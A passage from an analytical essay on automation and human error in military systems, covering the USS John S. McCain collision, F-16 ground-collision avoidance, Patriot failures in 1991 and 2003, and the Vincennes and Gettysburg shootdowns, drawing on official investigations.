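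Sanchez used backup mode because he distrusted the automation. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and most quickly resolved, and another false alarm had come less than an hour before the collision. But in trying to get more direct control, he removed the step that protected him from an accidental transfer. Miller and colleagues found that neither he nor the Navy clearly understood this danger.

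Investigators never established who transferred control of the steering. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the sailor supervising them all denied touching anything that could have caused the transfer. The system's logs showed no malfunction, so the Navy inferred that someone on watch had done it. The US National Transportation Safety Board thought the transfer probably began at the lee helm.

The helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, had been holding the rudder a few degrees to the right to keep the ship on course. The transfer set it to the centre, so the ship began drifting left. He turned the wheel, nothing happened, and he called out a loss of steering, as his training required. That was a fair description from his seat. But the sailor next to him had control of the steering without knowing it, and according to the NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational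 Oversight* (2019), steering was available throughout.

Uneven thrust from the propellers made the turn much worse. The McCain had two propeller shafts, and the crew normally kept their throttles linked, or "ganged", so that a change to one also changed the other. Moving speed control to the lee helm meant transferring each shaft separately, which unlinked the throttles. The sailor making the transfer had moved only the left shaft when Bordeaux's call interrupted him. The right shaft followed later, but the throttles stayed unlinked. When the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, the lee helmsman reduced only the left throttle. Professional Mariner, a trade magazine, gives the shaft speeds as 44 revolutions a minute on the left and 87 on the right. A ship driven harder on its right side turns left. According to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*,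 issued in October 2017, the right shaft kept its speed for another 68 seconds.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:19 | The captain orders a second sailor to take over the speed |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm, and the helmsman reports its loss |
| Over the next two minutes | The left shaft slows and the right does not, so the ship turns faster to the left |
| 05:23:01 | The station at the stern takes the steering |
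| 05:23:27 | The stern station regains it after the bridge briefly takes it back |
| 05:23:58 | The ships collide |

The officers believed the mistaken report of lost steering and concentrated on the steering. Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudder at zero while the ship swung left. That reading was a clue that something else was turning the ship, and the throttle display would have shown what. A small box of green text on each station's screen also named the station in control. Fourteen people were on watch on the bridge, but the NTSB concluded that the team was not monitoring how the lee helmsman carried out his orders.

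A large red button at the helm would have returned steering to that station at once. The NTSB concluded that pressing it when Bordeaux first called out would probably have prevented the collision. But many of the crew believed the button sent control to the stern. Miller and colleagues report that when an officer finally ordered the stern station to take over, a sailor on the bridge pressed the button to help, which took the steering back. (According to Professional Mariner, nobody pressed it.) The stern station was also still set to 33 degrees left, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, so the rudder swung hard the wrong way when that station took control.

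The crew could have seen the tanker without understanding any of this. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* quotes the NTSB's judgement that an alert bridge team could have cleared the tanker's bow until about 30 seconds before impact. The stern station got steady control 31 seconds before impact. Nobody on the McCain radioed nearby ships to report the problem, although the captain's standing orders required it. The Alnic's master thought the destroyer meant to pass ahead of him. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's investigators also faulted the tanker's crew for doing too little, but the NTSB concluded that the master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time.

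### Design, training and staffing

In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was a lack of effective Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The board listed the use of backup mode as a contributing factor. It concluded separately that the design of the touch-screen controls had made the crew's mistakes more likely.

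Three faults in the design mattered most. Steering could pass between two stations within arm's reach of each other without both sailors agreeing, though only a distant emergency station really needed that ability. The display showing who had control was easy to miss. The on-screen throttles gave no physical sign that they no longer matched, whereas anyone near a pair of levers can see or feel that they are in different positions.

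The crew had so little training that it is hard to know how well a prepared crew would have coped with this design. The chief petty officer responsible for teaching the sailors had himself received only 30 minutes to an hour of instruction. Bordeaux had steered the ship alone only six times. The lee helmsman was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. Reading could not have made up for this, because the instructions on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* adds that the Navy's manual never mentioned the button for linking the shafts.

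The captain's navigator and second-in-command had advised him to post extra, specially qualified sailors before the ship entered the strait. He delayed this until 06:00 to let the crew sleep longer, because he had heard how exhausted the sailors of USS Fitzgerald had been before that destroyer's fatal collision two months earlier. The delay broke Navy policy, but his concern about fatigue was justified. The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous 24, and the lee helmsman said he had not slept at all that night. Senior officers had also waived the requirement to have a technician on board with special training in the system.

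One way to weigh these overlapping causes is to ask what would have stopped the accident. A confirmation step between the two bridge stations would probably have prevented the first mistake, even with a tired and untrained crew. A crew that understood the red button could have recovered in seconds despite the poor design. Extra people might have noticed the throttles or the tanker, but they might also have joined the search for a steering fault. The confirmation step is the most dependable of the three fixes because it does not have to be repeated for each new sailor.

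Sanchez and the chief petty officer pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty, after prosecutors dropped a homicide charge against Sanchez. According to Miller and colleagues, no one responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences. Yet the Navy's new instructions required every destroyer with the system to divide steering and speed between two sailors, which is what Sanchez had ordered. The NTSB disagreed with Sanchez about backup mode. It recommended that crews use the computer-assisted modes except in emergencies, which meant relying more on the automation, with better training.

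The Navy also decided to bring back physical throttles. A spokeswoman quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy putting physical throttles on destroyers* said that any sailor on the bridge would see at once if the levers did not match, and that a mechanical lock would join them. The first installation was due in the summer of 2020. In May 2023, sailors from the Fitzgerald practised on the new controls in a laboratory because their ship did not have them yet, according to DVIDS's *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*.

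### A machine that takes control from the pilot

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on F-16 and F-35 fighters has saved lives by taking control without anyone's approval. Pilots can faint in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, become disoriented in cloud, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. Older systems sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot can't respond to.

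The newer system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in an emergency recovery and compares it with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety margin. It waits until the last safe moment to recover, then rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override it. Fighters often dive towards the ground on purpose, so a dive alone does not trigger the system. It acts only when almost any alert pilot would already have pulled up.

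In 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona, and the aircraft dived as his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness. The US Air Force began using the system on F-16s in 2014 and on F-35s in 2019. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which builds both aircraft, credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

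This job suits a machine unusually well. The system only has to determine whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, based on the aircraft's position and movement and the height of the terrain. It does not have to judge identity or intent, as it would with an unidentified aircraft. A wrong intervention usually causes a few seconds of unwanted climbing. If the system fails to intervene when it should, the pilot is no worse off than without it, provided that pilots do not take more risks because they expect it to save them.

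An unwanted climb could spoil an attack or send the aircraft towards another one in formation, so the designers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions with the ground. The system depends on its map and position data, and it cannot save an aircraft that is too low or too slow to recover. Its success does not justify giving the same freedom to a machine that labels aircraft as hostile, because the evidence there is much weaker and a wrong intervention can kill everyone on board.

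### Drone boats in Navy tests

Reuters reported in August 2025 that one of the US Navy's uncrewed boats had stalled during a test off California and another had struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. He survived. A person with knowledge of both accidents blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The evidence is thinner than for the McCain, but the capsizing shows that uncrewed boats can still endanger people working beside them.

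## Patriot air defence in 1991 and 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has to identify objects in the sky, which the F-16's collision system does not. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

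### What the crew delegates

According to *Patriot*, a reference page from the think tank CSIS, 18 countries operate the system. A typical battery has a radar, a control station for the crew and several launchers. The battery's computer joins successive radar echoes into a track, which gives an object's height, speed and direction. It then labels the object as an aircraft, a cruise missile, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions. The label depends on how the object moves and whether it answers an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal. The computer also ranks the objects by threat.

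Patriot's operators are in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and they can abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard's crew gave the go-ahead, the computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable in a nuclear war, when a mistaken launch would have been a minor worry. But Patriot covers the lower sky, where friendly aircraft also fly and objects are harder to tell apart.

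At first, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode, and Hawley's early studies supported that advice for attacks by ordinary aircraft. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through every step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Hawley's main complaint about the mode is that operators had few ways to influence the computer's decisions, short of stopping it.

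### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, wounded 97. No Patriot launched to stop it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

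GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the system tracked a Scud. After the radar detected an object with a Scud's characteristics, the system used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the area where it should appear next, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud and continued to track it. The system filtered out everything outside the gate.

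The clock counted tenths of a second and stored the count as a whole number, which the computer then converted into seconds. One tenth has no exact value in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the remaining digits. GAO's figures imply that each tenth of a second came out about 0.000000095 seconds short. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to

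3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate away from the missile:

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere in its report, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the shift after 100 hours about 575 metres. Either shift was far too large for the system to track a Scud. The system lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which took about 20 hours, and the battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours.

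The crew could hardly have caught the error by watching the screen more closely, because the system had filtered out the radar returns that would have exposed it. With a missile outside the gate, the screen looked much the same as it did with no missile.

Israeli commanders used data recorders on their Patriots, while US commanders had decided against them for fear that a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February, the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Because the shift grows in proportion to time, Army officials could have calculated that the system would fail after 20 hours, but they never did. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. Patriot's designers had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours before moving to avoid detection by Soviet forces, but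 in the Gulf War batteries generally stayed in permanent positions.

The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the Scud hit, because wartime transport was slow to arrange. Until then, any crew could have reset the clock by turning the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. If officials had told crews in the warning to do this every eight hours, the range gate would have stayed accurate enough to track the Scud.

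Even if Patriot had tracked the missile, it might not have hit it. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute about how well Patriot performed against Scuds. The clock error left the soldiers in the barracks undefended, but nobody can say how likely Patriot would otherwise have been to save them.

### The Tornado

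Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base from a mission over Iraq, killing its pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and its navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams. The crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal, received no reply and fired.

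According to the British board of inquiry's findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the computer followed its classification rule, but the rule was too broad. It covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

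A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the label and the launch. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before take-off and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that the cockpit warning did not always show. The RAF had procedures for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but Main and Williams could not use them because they didn't know their IFF had failed.

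The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled all the Tornado's IFF equipment, the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 signal either.

The crew learned little when their IFF signal got no reply, because a missing reply was already one of the criteria for classifying the track as a missile. They needed information from another source, such as another unit's radar picture. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The board thought that with a better view of the wider airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with broken IFF. The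 board called this isolation "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its battalion, not that it fired without its crew.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had held fire, the Tornado's path would have changed, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But if it had been a real missile, it could have destroyed their radar or killed them while they waited. The crew followed their rules of engagement, which the board also criticised for doing too little to protect friendly aircraft. The people who wrote the return procedures for aircraft had not considered where the Patriots were either.

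### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted another check before any launch. Units left their computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, according to Hawley. The tactical director, who oversaw the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed target, its seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly, as The Register (2004) reported.

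Standby gave people a veto only if they remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, much as the McCain's crew did not know which station was steering. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had acted as they were trained.

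The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, gives a simpler account in which the system classified a coalition aircraft as a ballistic missile. The two accounts suggest different remedies. A reliable IFF reply might have corrected the label if the computer mislabelled White's aircraft, but if the track was false, even a working IFF could have failed to remove it.

Misidentification also endangered a Patriot crew. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked a US fighter, which then bombed the Patriot's radar. The Defense Science Board said the battery had been mistaken for an enemy one.

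### Why the crews trusted the system

The British board found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and covered little about false alarms. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that a series of earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach crews through their training or procedures, so crews could still believe that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The US Army's inquiry criticised the emphasis on routine drills and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

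In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defence branch, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. Operators of older systems did more of the work by hand, which kept them familiar with what was happening. A crew supervising an automatic system has less to do but more indicators to watch. When something unusual happens, the crew needs time to understand it before intervening, and may not have enough. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) write in *The Human Side of Automation* that operators also lose skills they rarely use.

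Automation can require more training, because operators have to understand how the computer reaches its decisions as well as how to run the equipment. After 1991, the Army instead reduced both the training and the experience of Patriot crews, encouraged by the system's apparent success against Scuds. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

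Hawley had made many of these arguments in an unpublished paper in 1992, and he clearly thinks the Army should have listened. That gives him a stake in this explanation, but the official inquiries also criticised the crews' training and their reliance on the system. He acknowledges that researchers like him are much better at predicting what kinds of error automation will cause than how many there will be or when they will happen.

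Hawley also blames the way the Pentagon develops weapons. The Pentagon sets detailed requirements at the start and leaves most testing until the design is nearly finished, when there is seldom time or money to change it. *Machine Failing* (2024) likewise links military accidents to flaws in how the armed forces buy and develop software, using the 2003 shootdowns as one of four cases.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

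In 2003, Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. A single Scud had killed 28 people at Dhahran, so the interceptions may have saved many more people than the two mistakes killed.

Sources disagree about how difficult these interceptions were. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) reports the doubts of Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who pointed out that Patriot had faced no Scuds in this war, only slower missiles that were easier to hit. Patriot had also failed to stop low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But it noted that their short range made the job harder,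 as did the need to intercept them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. But US Patriots made only 11 engagements, and the other nine were against missiles, so precision at the moment of firing was 82 per cent. To reach 99 per cent with only nine missiles to shoot at, Patriots could have shot down no more than one friendly aircraft per 450,000 flights or so. As in the hypothetical town of fighters and civilians, precision is lower because real targets are rare.

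Patriot's success against ballistic missiles does little to justify the Tornado shootdown. The system classified the nine missiles it intercepted as ballistic missiles, but it misclassified the Tornado in which Main and Williams died as an anti-radiation missile. US Patriots engaged no other target classified as an anti-radiation missile, so tighter criteria for that classification would not have prevented any of the nine interceptions. Tighter criteria might have let a real anti-radiation missile through in another war, but the board wanted the criteria to fit the threat from Iraq.

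The F/A-18 case presents a harder choice because the false track looked like the kind of missile Patriot was there to stop. Checking such a track leaves less time to intercept a real missile. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large missile attack, when operators who try to approve every step could be overwhelmed. He warns that trusting the system too little would also be dangerous in such an attack.

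### Changes after 2003

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission. The Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested.

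Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to approve each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) explains that this achieves what crews had wanted from putting the launchers on standby, without the same drawbacks. The Army also added checks on firing decisions and began using incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's labels. These changes directly address excessive trust in the system, but Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not substantially longer and that personnel practices still moved operators on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, crews continued to make similar mistakes, especially when events departed from the script.

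The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air-defence systems. The senior RAF commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry called for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of failure. Both measures would have given Main and Williams a chance to learn that their IFF equipment was not working. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Britain then took steps to install new IFF equipment on all its Tornados.

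Little is publicly known about how Patriot crews identified aircraft in 2025 and 2026. In 2017 the US Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot launch, but the rules may have changed since then, and other countries that operate the system may have different ones. Commentators have blamed friendly fire for the loss of several Ukrainian F-16s, but official investigations had not confirmed this by March 2026, according to Newsbomb's *Το «κακό συνήθειο» με τις καταρρίψεις από φίλια πυρά* (2026).

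That month, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait in what US Central Command called an apparent friendly-fire incident. All six crew members ejected safely, according to NDTV's *From Aircraft To Lives*. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired on the jets by mistake, according to Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification*. Kuwait also has Patriots, which had been an obvious possible cause. If the Journal's report is correct, a fighter pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews of 2003.

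## The Aegis warships Vincennes and Gettysburg

Aegis, the combat system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, defends ships roughly as Patriot defends a base on land. The crews of two Aegis cruisers have shot down aircraft that were no threat to them. In 1988 USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In 2024 USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter, whose crew survived. The Vincennes's equipment worked well and held the right information, while the Gettysburg's strike group had had trouble with its identification equipment for weeks.

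### Aegis and its preset rules

Aegis connects a ship's radar, IFF equipment and missiles through shared computers. The radar follows many aircraft at once, and the computers give each aircraft a track number and store its position, course, speed, altitude and IFF replies. They send this data to other ships by radio data link and display it in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights. In 1988 Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and the Vincennes's radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

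A captain sets rules in advance for what Aegis may do automatically. The Navy calls these rules doctrine. Each one specifies an action and the criteria a track must meet to trigger it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) describes several of the Vincennes's rules. One made Aegis send IFF signals once a minute to tracks more than five nautical miles away. Another alerted the crew to aircraft approaching within certain ranges. A third labelled an unknown aircraft "assumed enemy" if it was at least 30 miles away, above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

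A captain can also let Aegis fire on its own at tracks that meet preset criteria, as a Patriot crew can in automatic mode. On the day of the shootdown, one of the Vincennes's two short-range guns was in an automatic anti-aircraft mode, with a "hold fire" setting on. To launch the long-range missiles that hit the airliner, several people had to press a series of buttons and the captain had to turn a key.

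### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz after one fired at its helicopter. The ship entered Iranian waters during the fight. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighter jets also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US investigation, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes, logs and crew testimony. Times below are local to Iran, and distances are in nautical miles.

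| Time | Distance from ship | Recorded altitude (feet) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 | The radar detects the airliner over the runway, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 | 2,500 | The airliner's track number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
| 10:19 | 40 | 4,000 | The ship broadcasts its first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 | The identification supervisor reports a possible F-14 fighter |
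| 10:21 | 28 | 7,000 | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain decides to wait |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 | A crew member begins calling out a falling altitude |
| 10:24:05 | 12 | 12,370 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The label "assumed enemy" came from a standing order of the regional command, not from the Aegis rule, whose criteria the airliner never came close to meeting. The order told crews to apply the label to every track that originated in Iran. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, ordered a correction to that guidance after the shootdown.

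The crew had other reasons to expect an attack. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Navy afterwards stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian operation around the Fourth of July. Iran had moved at least one F-14 to Bandar Abbas eight days before the shootdown. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times, and only two of those challenges were to airliners.

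But these challenges poorly reflected the mix of aircraft taking off from Bandar Abbas. The timetable listed six airliner departures that day, while F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day. The identification supervisor checked the timetable when the track appeared, but Flight 655 had been scheduled to leave at 09:50, so its actual departure time matched nothing on the list.

### The misread identification signal

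An airliner and a military jet can both reply to IFF Mode III, which air traffic control uses. Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft equipped with it. The identification supervisor saw a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which US intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced it to the room. Two colleagues also remembered seeing it. The data tapes show that the airliner sent only its Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit.

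The supervisor had used a separate device that showed IFF replies from whatever was inside a range window he set by hand. He had placed the window over Bandar Abbas, and it did not move with the airliner. The weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface. Crist thought it plausible that the reply came from a military aircraft on the ground at the airport. Aegis itself matched each IFF reply to a track, so its own display showed the correct reply for the airliner.

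Another crew member then labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens in front of the captain and his senior officers, although the identification was a guess based on one reading. One officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show that he had heard, but nobody pursued the question.

The ship's warnings might have cleared up the mistake if the pilots had answered. But five of the nine warnings were on a military distress frequency, where airliners were not expected to answer. The other four, on the civilian distress frequency, addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed. Fogarty found that such wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. The pilots were talking to air traffic control and made a routine position report in the last minute of the flight. The ship's only radio that could have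 picked this up stayed tuned to the civilian distress frequency, and retuning it could take an hour.

### A climbing aircraft that the crew reported as descending

The tapes show the airliner climbing continuously, and the ship's radar and the altitude in the airliner's IFF replies confirm this. But several crew members remembered it descending, and together their accounts describe an aircraft diving at the ship.

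| Distance from ship | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | Altitude a crew member remembered (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| At launch | over 12,000 | 6,000 to 7,000 |

The tactical information coordinator, whose job was to keep senior officers informed about the air picture, was the main source of the false reports. He feared that the gunboats were distracting everyone, so he called out the range and falling altitude whenever there was a gap on the internal circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

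The design of the displays made his mistake harder to catch. The large screens could show an aircraft's identity, course and speed, but its current altitude appeared only as a number on the smaller console screens, with no sign of whether it was rising or falling. To tell that an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare two readings of the number. This aircraft climbed from 9,200 to 12,000 feet in a little over a minute, as its range fell from 22 to 14 miles.

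The air-warfare officer beside Rogers had the aircraft's altitude on the console in front of him. He passed on the report of a descent without looking, and told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on him. The officer acted on a colleague's spoken report instead of the system's correct output, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. A crew that trusted its screens as readily as the Patriot crews did in 2003 would have known that the aircraft was climbing.

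Fogarty never fully explained the false descent. A psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised him suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people under stress are so sure of what is happening that they reject or misperceive information that contradicts their belief. The explanation fits the coordinator, who had no doubt that he was watching an F-14 attack. But the two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and their diagnosis is hard to test.

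The change of track number is another possible explanation. The Vincennes had first given the airliner number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, reported it over the data link as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to the same aircraft, adopted the Sides's number and dropped its own. Three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly jet more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would then have seen another aircraft's data.

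One operator did call up 4474, for five seconds, about two minutes before the missiles launched. That jet was flying at 448 knots. Two crew members remembered the approaching aircraft flying at 445 or 450 knots, when the airliner's speed was about 380. Confusing the two aircraft could explain the speeds they remembered, but it cannot easily explain the low altitudes, because the jet was above 11,000 feet. Both men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through as it climbed and again as it fell after the missiles hit. They may have seen the later reading and remembered it as earlier, though that would not explain why the coordinator was reporting a descent before the launch.

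People on the Sides did better with much of the same information. Two of them recalled identifying the track as an airliner and telling an officer, but the officer did not remember hearing it. The Sides's captain saw the aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat to his ship. His task was easier because he was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards him.

The Vincennes crew mistakenly reported to headquarters that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the plane had been diving, at more than 500 miles an hour and outside its usual air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

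Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crowe doubted that this one report decided whether Rogers fired, because the aircraft was still unidentified, silent and closing on the ship. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crist's view seems more persuasive, because Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles, despite his air-warfare officer's request, when the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He might well have waited again without the report of a descent.

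Both men still defended Rogers's decision given the information he had. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, the air-warfare officer was faulted for not properly verifying what he told the captain. The published copy of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a memo in which the defence secretary ordered an administrative censure withdrawn.

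### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the Gettysburg was in the Red Sea with the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The carrier's jets were returning from strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The ships had spent several hours defending themselves against Houthi drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Business Insider, which reviewed the Navy's command investigation, the Gettysburg's crew mistook two returning F/A-18s for cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed the first jet, and another narrowly missed the second. The crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire.

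IFF and Link 16, the two main sources of information that could have exposed the mistake, were unreliable. Link 16 is a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions and tracks. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found Link 16 had "noticeably degraded" in the preceding weeks, with regular outages. IFF had also failed repeatedly, and the strike group had done almost nothing about it. Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* also reports problems with the cruiser's own radar and with the radar on the carrier's surveillance aircraft, though its account is second-hand.

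Under these conditions, a missing IFF reply was even weaker evidence than usual that a track was hostile. The crew needed to know how much to discount missing information, but the Gettysburg had entered the region only four days earlier, so they had little shared experience to help them.

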